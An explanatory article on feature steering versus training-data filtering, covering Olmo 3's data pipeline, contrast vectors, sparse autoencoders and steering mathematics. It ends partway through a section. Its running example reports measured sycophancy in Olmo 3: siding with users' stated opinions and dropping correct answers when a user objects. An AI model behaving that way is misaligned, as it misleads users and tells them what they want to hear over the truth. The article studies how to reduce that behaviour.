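# Feature steering in language models, and how it differs from data filtering

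## What are feature steering and data filtering, and when does each act?

Feature steering and data filtering are two ways of changing what a language model writes. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It does this with its weights, a large set of numbers learned in training that stay fixed while it answers. For each text it processes, it also computes a temporary set of numbers called activations.

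Data filtering removes documents, or parts of them, from a training set before a model learns from it. The model therefore ends up with different weights, which it uses for every later answer. Feature steering changes a trained model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It moves the activations along a direction that represents a concept, which makes that concept more or less present in what the model writes.

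A feature is a concept that the model represents internally, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or agreeing with whoever is asking.

### From raw text to weights

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published the training text, the code and copies of the model at each stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, the smaller with about seven billion weights.

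Most of its text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and filtered them with rules that take little compute. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites. Other rules removed pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols, repetitive, or not in English. The length rules removed the most documents, about 103 billion, while the blocklist removed only about 2 billion. This left 38.7 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. The team drew the final training mix from these pages, academic PDFs, code and some smaller sources, repeating some of the better pages and leaving out many of the worse ones. The mix used 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those in the original crawl.

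Some filters use a language model instead of a simple rule. For the PDFs, the team had another model check the first page of each for personal details, such as those in a bank statement, and removed 4.9 per cent of the documents left at that point.

These filters aim to produce clean, usable text rather than to change a particular behaviour of the finished model. The filtering that people compare with steering has a narrower aim. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), for example, describes removing text related to dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons) from the training set, and finds that the models' general abilities were unaffected. Both kinds of filtering work in much the same way. A rule or a classifier sorts the documents, and the model never trains on the rejected ones.

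The text that remains after filtering goes through a tokenizer, which cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The loss measures how bad each prediction was. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Olmo 3 7B was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, which means about 1.4 million adjustments. By the end, a document's influence is spread over billions of weights and mixed with that of everything else, so filtering has to happen before training because deleting the file afterward won't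 remove that influence.

Two shorter rounds followed, one of 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering, and one of 50 billion tokens with many long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Most of the money goes into training this base model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, that took about 47 of the 56 days of training, on up to 1,024 processors, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole run at $2.75 million. A developer who changes the pretraining filter and wants to see the effect at full scale has to pay most of that again.

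Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. It then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and finally reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program or a judging model scores highly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.2 million examples in the last round of SFT and about 260,000 pairs for DPO. A developer can filter these training sets, as well as the web pages used to train the base model, before the stage that uses them.

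To check that a model still works after filtering or steering, researchers often measure its loss on ordinary text, where a rise indicates damage, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Instruct model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU after SFT, 69.1 after DPO, and 69.1 at the end of training. If a filter or a steering direction lowered that score to 60, it would have impaired the model beyond the intended change. A steady score is weaker evidence that the model is unharmed, since MMLU tests what a model can state and is a poor measure of how it tends to behave.

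### From a prompt to an answer

Once training ends, the weights stop changing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a model then turns a prompt into an answer. The tokenizer converts the prompt into token numbers ("cat" might become 1777), and the model looks up a vector for each one, a list of numbers learned in training. In Olmo 3 7B, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. At every token, each layer combines the vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, written *h*. Most steering changes this part of the activations.

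After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final token by one more matrix of weights, and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score *z* and dividing by the total:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing these by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a training step, the loss would be 0.41 if the first word were the correct one and 2.41 if the third were. To generate text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. A 200-token answer takes 200 runs, which all use the same weights but each compute new activations.

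Steering acts inside these runs. At some layer, the developer replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the direction for the concept and α, the steering strength, sets how far to move along it. A negative α moves away from the concept. The later layers process the altered vector as usual, which changes the final logits. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that repeating the change at successive tokens lets it influence the whole response. Developers find the direction by comparing activations on contrasting texts, or by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

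Some researchers use "feature steering" only for steering with directions from sparse autoencoders. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used it for "clamping", which means holding one such feature at a chosen value while the model runs. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) follows their usage. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) treats autoencoder methods as one of several families of methods that intervene on activations at run time, and "feature steering" has that wider sense here. In either sense, the method relies on a concept corresponding at least roughly to a direction. Braun thinks this almost certainly doesn't hold for every feature, but is a usable approximation for some.

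Other interventions act at other stages. Curated fine-tuning happens between pretraining and use, when the developer changes the model's weights by training it on examples selected or written to show the wanted behaviour. Prompting happens during use, when an instruction such as "be frank" becomes part of the model's input and affects the activations through normal processing. Output screening happens last, when a separate check blocks or replaces what the model has written. People often call this filtering too, but it doesn't remove anything from the training data.

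### A developer who wants less flattery

Suppose a developer has a chat model that flatters its users. It calls one user's doubtful business plan brilliant, and it gives in when another user disputes a correct sum. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tendency to flatter and affirm a user's beliefs. Sycophancy is a tendency, whereas the biology in *Deep Ignorance* was knowledge, something a model can state. The model that gave in over the sum already had the right answer. The developer wants to change this tendency without making the model less capable.

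One option is to change the training data, and it helps to know which stage of training introduced the flattery. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on Olmo 3 7B after each stage. The scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more flattery.

| What the test counts | Base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
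| Siding with an opinion the user has stated | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

A model that agreed and disagreed equally often would score 50 on the opinion test, so the base model already leans well towards the user before any fine-tuning. SFT then accounts for 31 of the 34 points by which the personal advice score rises, but it lowers the opinion score. The biggest jump on opinions, from 81.8 to 93.5, comes with reinforcement learning, the same stage that left MMLU at 69.1. This makes the problem hard to solve with a filter, because no single training set holds all the flattery, and reinforcement learning supplies prompts and rewards, with no example answers to remove.

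Yang and colleagues also searched for the data responsible. They ran samples of each dataset through the finished model and measured how far the activations lay along a direction for sycophancy. In Olmo 3, the SFT data and the preference data had similar scores (0.052 and 0.066, where the average training text scores zero), but the model was trained on about 17 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets were all SFT sets. The scores suggest which datasets might be responsible, but the researchers say they are not causal proof, and they did not retrain the model without those datasets. The highest-scoring datasets also tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the measure may be detecting a cheerful tone as well as flattery.

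Steering doesn't require finding the training data responsible for a behavior or retraining the model. Yang and colleagues subtracted the same sycophancy direction at layer 13, at every token, while the finished Olmo 3 model answered 20 prompts that contained plausible but mistaken beliefs. The average sycophancy score, which a judging model gave on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 27.2 to 16.2. Twelve answers became less sycophantic and none became more so, while the coherence score fell only slightly, from 92.5 to 90.8. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) likewise uses a negative multiplier on a direction of this kind to reduce sycophancy in Gemma and Qwen models.

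Twenty prompts is a small sample, although the fall is more than three times its standard error. The effect was also asymmetric, since adding the direction moved the average by only 0.8 points, where one would expect a clear rise in flattery. Yang and colleagues attribute this to their rule for choosing the layer. The experiment did not change Olmo 3's weights, so a developer who wanted to release the less flattering version would have to subtract the direction every time the model runs.

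## How is a direction for a concept found?

To make Olmo 3 flatter its users less, Yang and colleagues subtracted a vector of 4,096 numbers that represented sycophancy. Such a vector can be derived from contrasting texts or taken from the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder.

### Neurons, directions and superposition

Turning down a single neuron, which is one number among the activations, rarely works as a way to reduce flattery. This is because a concept usually involves many neurons, each of which usually responds to several unrelated concepts too.

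The standard explanation is superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value (1/√4,096). A model can therefore give a great many concepts their own directions, with slight interference between them.

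For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then has the value −0.5 for both the second and third concepts, so its value alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

Templeton and colleagues combined superposition with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions. If the hypothesis is right, the position of *h* along *v* indicates how strongly the concept is present, and moving *h* along *v* changes how strongly the later layers respond to the concept. The hypothesis doesn't imply that every concept has a single direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, cite earlier experiments in which some concepts needed a space of several dimensions. The hypothesis also doesn't guarantee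 that a given method finds the direction the model uses.

### Subtracting one average from another

For a contrast vector, the developer collects texts with and without the trait, runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one layer and subtracts the averages:

*v* = mean(*h* with the trait) − mean(*h* without it)

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a typical version with about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Both halves of a pair use the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. The researchers read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, average the differences between the two halves across all pairs, and scale the result to length 1.

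Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with flattery and the second with length. Two flattering answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two frank answers of the same lengths give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference between them is *v* = (3, 0). Subtracting *v* from a flattering answer at (4, 2) moves it to (1, 2), which makes it frank without changing its length.

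Now suppose the flattering examples are also longer, at (3, 5) and (5, 7). Their average is (4, 6), and *v* becomes (3, 4). This vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the flattery axis and 0.8 with the length axis, so it mostly represents length. Subtracting it from the same answer at (4, 2) gives (1, −2), which is frank but shorter than anything in the examples. If the flattering texts were all cheerful, the vector would include a cheerful tone too. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because averaging cancels random differences but keeps any difference that most of the pairs share.

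The developer can instead match the pairs for length, or remove the unwanted part afterwards. If *u* is a unit vector for the confound, here (0, 1), then *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u* gives (3, 4) − 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 0). This only works for a confound the developer has thought of. In a real model, the subtraction can also remove some of the flattery, because the two directions may not be exactly at right angles.

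*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested the problem on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. The researchers built one set of examples with a natural mix of topics, and another of equal size with about 90 per cent of its examples from one topic. Their method was similar to the contrast vector, but it subtracted an overall average instead of the average for opposite texts. The score fell from 0.565 with the natural mix to 0.306 with the skewed set, and the vector from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the direction for the topic. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583. A developer could easily produce such an extreme skew by taking all the flattering examples from, say, business advice.

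Other confounds are harder to spot by reading the texts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. When most of the model's mistakes fall in one class, the vector found by subtracting activations on failures from activations on successes mainly represents the difference between the two answers. Steering with that vector pushes the model towards one answer, whatever the sentences mean.

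*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) reports a related problem with BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias and offers "unknown" as an answer. Steering with a contrast vector changed how often the model chose "unknown", which can change the bias score even if the model's preferences stay the same. The score fell in all 11 categories on questions whose text leaves the answer open, but in only eight on questions with a definite answer.

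Even when the labels are correct, the resulting vector depends on which questions are used. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two vectors, each the average difference between correct and wrong answers over 80 pairs of questions. The vectors pointed in different directions because the questions differed.

One quick check is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Braun measured this with *d*′, the distance between the group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the averages are 3 apart and each group has a spread of 1, *d*′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 6, *d*′ is 0.5, and adding the same vector every time will suit few of the individual texts. Across 36 datasets, steering tended to be stronger and to move fewer cases the wrong way when *d*′ was higher. However, *d*′ can't detect a confound. If the flattering texts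 are long and the frank ones are short, the groups will separate very well even if the vector represents length rather than flattery.

### Which text, which token and which layer?

The developer also has to decide where to read the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that text displaying the behaviour, such as a set of flattering answers, is one of the worst choices, although it is a natural one. They tested three models on 20 targets, including mentioning cats, sounding angry, using many emoji and refusing requests. They kept the steering procedure the same and changed only the text and token positions used to compute the vector. The table gives the share of answers that showed the target and stayed readable, averaged over four families of targets.

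| Text behind the vector | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the behaviour | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and an answer that shows it | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The emoji prompt, for example, was an instruction to answer every question in an emoji-heavy style, followed by a question. At the prompt's last token, the model is about to produce emoji but hasn't yet. Ye and colleagues think taking activations there works because they reflect what the model is about to do, while activations from a finished answer reflect text already written. To test this, they wrote prompts that stopped just before a target word. The one for "dog" was an unfinished sentence about feeling less stressed during the week. With an instruction and a few examples in front, these prompts did best in all three models.

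The advantage of the plain prompt is less certain, because averaging over the prompt and answer did slightly better for the Qwen model (0.527 against 0.506). Every figure is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer who tries only one setting should expect lower figures.

Most researchers start with a layer near the middle of the model. Templeton and colleagues chose one because they expected to find abstract concepts there. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports tests of features throughout Llama 3.1 8B, in which the middle layers gave the best control. Steering at early layers tended to produce chaotic text, and steering at late layers had little effect.

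In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which a feature raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, 3 per cent of the features they tested about halfway through the model never produced that increase, compared with 46 per cent at 86 per cent of its depth. The late features did change refusals when pushed hard in the opposite direction, but producing the increase required more strength than the researchers allowed.

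Middle layers aren't best for every concept. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) looked for features that control which language a model writes in, and found that removing them generally had the largest effect in the later layers. A model chooses its words late in the computation, so a direction for German may belong in those layers even if one for refusal does not.

### Learning a whole dictionary

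A contrast vector answers one question that the developer thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns many directions at once, without labelled examples. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature activations *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

Here *W*_enc is a matrix of learned weights, *b*_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild *h* from the features that remain:

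*ĥ* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Each column *d*ᵢ of *W*_dec is the direction for feature *i*, and this is the vector that a developer adds when steering. Training adjusts both parts to lower the following loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. The sum includes the length ‖*d*ᵢ‖ because the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making every *f*ᵢ tiny and every *d*ᵢ huge, without making the description any simpler.

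The penalty pushes most features to zero for any given token. In the earlier example, *h* = (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) for flattery and (0, 1) for length, the SAE reconstructs *h* using activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also holds (0.6, 0.8), a single activation of 5 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 5λ. If flattery and length usually occur together in the training text, the dictionary with the lower penalty has a single feature for long flattery. An SAE avoids the biases of a developer's hand-picked pairs, but correlations in ordinary text can still shape what it learns.

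In the largest early test, in 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Some features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead features made up 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 65 per cent of the largest, which therefore had only about 12 million live features. The larger dictionaries also split some features into narrower ones. Ronge and colleagues note that a single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to eleven features in the largest.

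Training doesn't give the features names. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model describe what those texts have in common. They can test the description by having a model use it to predict where the feature will activate in other texts. For the Claude features they examined closely, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well each description fit about 1,000 examples that activated the feature. Almost all of the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which they later used for steering, were on mentions of the bridge, while weaker ones included mentions of other landmarks.

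Anthropic did not release Claude's weights, so later work relies on public dictionaries for smaller models. Llama Scope covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 features per layer. Gemma Scope 2 (2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, and Qwen-Scope covers Qwen models. Many of these dictionaries replace the penalty with a stricter rule, such as keeping only the *K* largest activations for each token. Some dictionaries come from base models, and researchers apply them to the fine-tuned versions, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did with Qwen and Gemma.

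Training a dictionary of features takes far more computing resources than using pairs. With fifty pairs, the developer runs the model a hundred times and does a subtraction, but has to repeat the work for every new behaviour. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B on 77 million activation vectors. Its encoder and decoder have about 537 million weights between them, and the vectors would fill some 630 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Once the dictionary is trained, developers can use it for any concept it contains.

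Picking features from a finished dictionary takes little data. Wong and colleagues used about 100 sentences per language. For each language, they listed the features active on all the sentences, then removed those also active on random strings of tokens. This eliminated nearly all of them, because most were responding to things like punctuation and spacing. In Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five per language remained. Removing a language's top two features from the activations raised the model's loss on text in that language and hardly affected its loss on the others, but removing the English features had almost no effect.

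### When the label doesn't match the effect

That last test matters because a label describes the text that activates a feature, which may not match the feature's effect on the text that follows. Steering depends on that effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on text about business and competition but makes the model write about war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but a developer who read only the activating texts wouldn't expect the result. This would matter much less for data filtering, where a feature only has to recognise documents.

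Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well a feature's label describes its effect on a model's output. They steered separately with the feature and with two random ones, then had a judging model pick the output that matched the label. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, labels based on the texts that activate a feature succeeded 49.2 per cent of the time, and labels based on the feature's effect succeeded 56.5 per cent of the time. To write the second kind, the researchers multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits, which gives the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence did best.

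Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this into a way of choosing features. They gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplified one feature strongly and checked whether its promoted tokens became more likely. The calculation takes the promoted token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and computes

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*

where *r* is the token's rank, |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary and *p* is the token's probability. The output score is *P* with the feature amplified minus *P* without it. It is close to 1 when the feature makes one of its own words almost certain to come next.

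One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model was active on the word "primary" and had an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strength and produced "school school school" at high strength. A feature in layer 22 scored 0.808 and promoted the word "hair", but it did not promote the tokens that activated it most strongly. Steering with it at the right strength produced a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features that both detected and produced the same words were rare in the sample of 100 from each layer.

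Dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average AxBench result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to AxBench's published scores for SAEs, which were lower than those Arad and colleagues got without filtering. The filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the test, so they don't show how to steer towards those concepts. Because the score depends on particular words, it suits "hair" better than a tendency such as flattery, which can be expressed in almost any words.

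The 2026 experiments support testing features for their effects, but also show that one test isn't enough. Khan and colleagues first picked the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text, then dropped those that barely changed the model's output. Of the 100 features they kept at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, 12 never raised refusals by at least 10 points, and the same was true of 27 of 100 two layers later. Their keyword test detected only 57.5 per cent of refusals, so some of these features may have worked unnoticed. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics doesn't give the best steering.

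Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a feature's label at several steering strengths instead of one. The feature, from Qwen3-1.7B, activated on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered with it at five strengths on eight questions about the model's identity, and collected 12 answers per question at each strength. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the answers contained a disclaimer. That share fell to 34.4 per cent at a strength of 500, about a third of the typical length of *h*, and to zero at 1,000, although turning up a disclaimer feature should have kept it high. At 500 the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher. Only 12 of those 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, so much of the change came with damaged text.

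A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence that a label can miss a large effect. Turning it down cut disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent, as its label would suggest, but every answer was also written in the first person plural ("we"), up from 5.6 per cent. The text was about as varied as normal. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other switch of this kind in which the text stayed coherent, so the result doesn't show that such effects are common.

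They also found effects that appeared only when several features were changed together. Three Qwen features had labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder, which have no obvious connection to recipes. Turning down any one of them left instructions for tomato soup intact, but when all three were turned down, some recipes kept their layout and were filled with meaningless codes. Across all prompts, this happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 under random changes that distorted the activations equally.

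Ronge and colleagues examined individual features in Llama 3.1 8B. The one that worked best, in layer 18, was active on mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Another feature, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but was active on the letters "coff". When the researchers turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". This feature's effect matched its activity, and only its label was wrong. A feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" better shows that a feature can detect a concept without making the model produce it. It was active on "Racing Pigeon", but when the researchers turned it up and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin at all three strengths they tried.

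They chose these examples to test the method's weak points and did not estimate how often labels fail. Still, they found more than 150 features with "coffee" in their descriptions, including three with identical labels that behaved differently. A developer who searches a dictionary by name therefore gets many candidates and has little basis for choosing among them.

Contrast vectors need the same kind of check, because a vector that separates two sets of texts may not produce the difference between them when used for steering. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* accepted a set of test prompts only if steering on them changed the intended behaviour, as scored by a separate judge, at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour measured.

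## How does adding a direction change what the model writes?

Once a developer has a direction that works, the simplest way to use it is to add a multiple of it to the residual stream at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Adding a direction shifts the model's activations by the same amount at every token, whatever the text is about. But a concept is stronger at some tokens than at others, so subtracting a fixed amount removes too little of it at some tokens and too much at others.

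Removal takes away only as much of the concept as is there. If *v* has length 1, the dot product *h*·*v* gives the position of *h* along *v*, and this formula brings it to zero:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) removes a direction to reduce social bias. Some inputs produce more bias than others, so making the same adjustment to every input would over-correct some of them. The removal is applied at every token, but only at one layer.

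Clamping moves *h* to a chosen position *c* along *v*, and removal is the case where *c* is zero:

*h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *h*·*v*)*v*

With a sparse autoencoder, the activation *f*ᵢ that the encoder computes for a feature takes the place of *h*·*v*. Templeton and colleagues split *h* into the autoencoder's reconstruction *ĥ* and an error *e*, the part it fails to reconstruct. They set the feature to *c* within the reconstruction and added the error back:

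*h*′ = *ĥ* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ + *e* = *h* + (*c* − *f*ᵢ)*d*ᵢ

The two sides are equal because *ĥ* + *e* = *h*. Dropping the error *e* would remove, at every token, the part of Claude's activations that the dictionaries left unexplained, which was up to 35 per cent of the variation.

A simpler version doesn't need the autoencoder at run time. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, multiply the feature's direction by the feature's maximum activation and a chosen coefficient, store the result, and add it to *h* as an ordinary steering vector. When the feature is inactive, this has the same effect as clamping its activation to the maximum times the coefficient.

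### A model with two words

Suppose a model knows only two words, A and B, and its activations at some token are *h* = (2, 1, 0). The first number is the logit for A and the second is the logit for B, so the softmax function gives A a probability of 73 per cent and B 27 per cent. The steering direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1.

| Change | New *h* | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
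| None | (2, 1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Add 5*v* | (5, 5, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Add 10*v* | (8, 9, 0) | 27% | 73% |
| Remove *v* | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 80% | 20% |

Each unit of α adds 0.6 to the logit for A and 0.8 to the logit for B, so five units close the gap of 1 between them. For removal, *h*·*v* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the formula subtracts 2*v*, or (1.2, 1.6, 0). This lowers the logit for B more than the logit for A, so A becomes more likely than it was without steering.

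At this token, subtracting a fixed 2*v* would have the same effect as removal. At another token, where *h* = (1, 0.5, 0), *h*·*v* is only 1, so subtracting 2*v* would push it past zero to −1.

The same example shows why the reconstruction error matters. Suppose an autoencoder has *v* as one of its features and reconstructs *h* as 1.5*v*, or (0.9, 1.2, 0). The error is then (1.1, −0.2, 0). Clamping the feature to 6.5 and adding the error back gives (5, 5, 0), the same tie as before. If the developer left out the error, the probability of A would fall from 73 to 43 per cent even without steering.

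In this example, the words depend directly on the steered vector. In a real model, more layers follow the steered one, the model rescales the vector before using it (normalisation), and adding the direction changes the logits of around 100,000 tokens.

### From the steered layer to the next word

A push in the middle of a model reaches the output by two routes. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, α*v* itself stays there until the end. The later layers also read the altered stream, and therefore add something different from what they would have added otherwise. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the resulting logits as

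*y*(α) = LN(*h* + α*v* + *R*(α)) *W*ᵀ

where LN is the normalisation, *W* has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and *R*(α) stands for everything in the final stream that doesn't come directly from *h* or α*v*, including the later layers' response to the push.

The direct route favours words whose rows in *W* point in a similar direction to *v*. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered very strongly towards sycophancy, the most likely next tokens included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". The effect of the other route depends on the prompt, because the later layers combine the added direction with whatever else is in the stream. If the direction represents flattery and the prompt asks about a business plan, those layers can turn a general tendency to praise into praise of that plan.

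The words a model writes while steered become part of its input for the words that follow. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a vector by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". When they added this vector, the model continued a sentence about going up to a friend by mentioning an episode of something called "Wedding Season". With those words in the text, even an unsteered model would probably keep writing about weddings.

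Small changes in each token's probabilities add up over a long answer. Suppose steering raises the chance of a wedding word from 0.1 to 1 per cent at each token. If the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one such word in a 200-token answer would rise from 18 to 87 per cent. In fact, the tokens aren't independent. The first wedding word makes others more likely, so the answer can end up full of them.

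### Which layer, and which tokens?

When a direction is added after an early layer, many later layers can build on the change, but they can also distort or counteract it. After a late layer, the direction affects the output mostly directly, and the model has little computation left to fit the concept into a sensible sentence. In the wedding experiment on GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, steering already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6 and then became less effective. At layer 6, more than 90 per cent of the outputs were about weddings, compared with about 2 per cent without steering.

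*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) proposes an explanation of why some layers work better than others for changing the language a model writes in. Steering needs a layer where the languages are distinct enough for the added direction to select one, but still share enough structure for the model to write fluently. The researchers computed a contrast vector for each of 21 languages and measured the share, *f*, of the variation in the vectors' correlations that one common pattern explained. They used 1 − *f* to measure how distinct the languages were, and chose the layers where the two values were equal (*f* = 0.5). A developer can calculate this before any steering experiments. Whether the same balance matters for a trait such as flattery is an open question, because the measure needs a family of related concepts to compare.

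The choice of which tokens to steer matters because of attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. Adding a direction at one token can influence every later token, even those the developer doesn't steer. Turner and colleagues relied on this when they added their vectors at only some positions in the prompt. Templeton and colleagues instead steered at every token, including those the model had just written, so the direction was added again at each step of the answer.

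Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, provide some evidence about which tokens matter most, although they tested a form of fine-tuning rather than steering. They used LoRA, which trains a small update to each of the model's weight matrices. The update kept 83 per cent of its benefit when they applied it only to the question's tokens, and 12 per cent when they applied it only to the answer's tokens. These results come from six tasks in 18 models, and every task had answers that are either right or wrong. A tone that has to last through a long reply may depend more on steering the reply itself.

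### Why too much steering produces nonsense

Steering more strongly towards joy can make some joyful words less likely, because the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. Suppose the only candidates are "the", "glad" and "joyful", with logits of 4, 1 and −2, and each unit of steering strength α adds nothing to "the", 1 to "glad" and 2 to "joyful". Without steering, "glad" has a probability of about 5 per cent. At α = 3 the three logits are equal, so "glad" rises to 33 per cent. At α = 6 it falls back to about 5 per cent, because "joyful" now has about 95 per cent.

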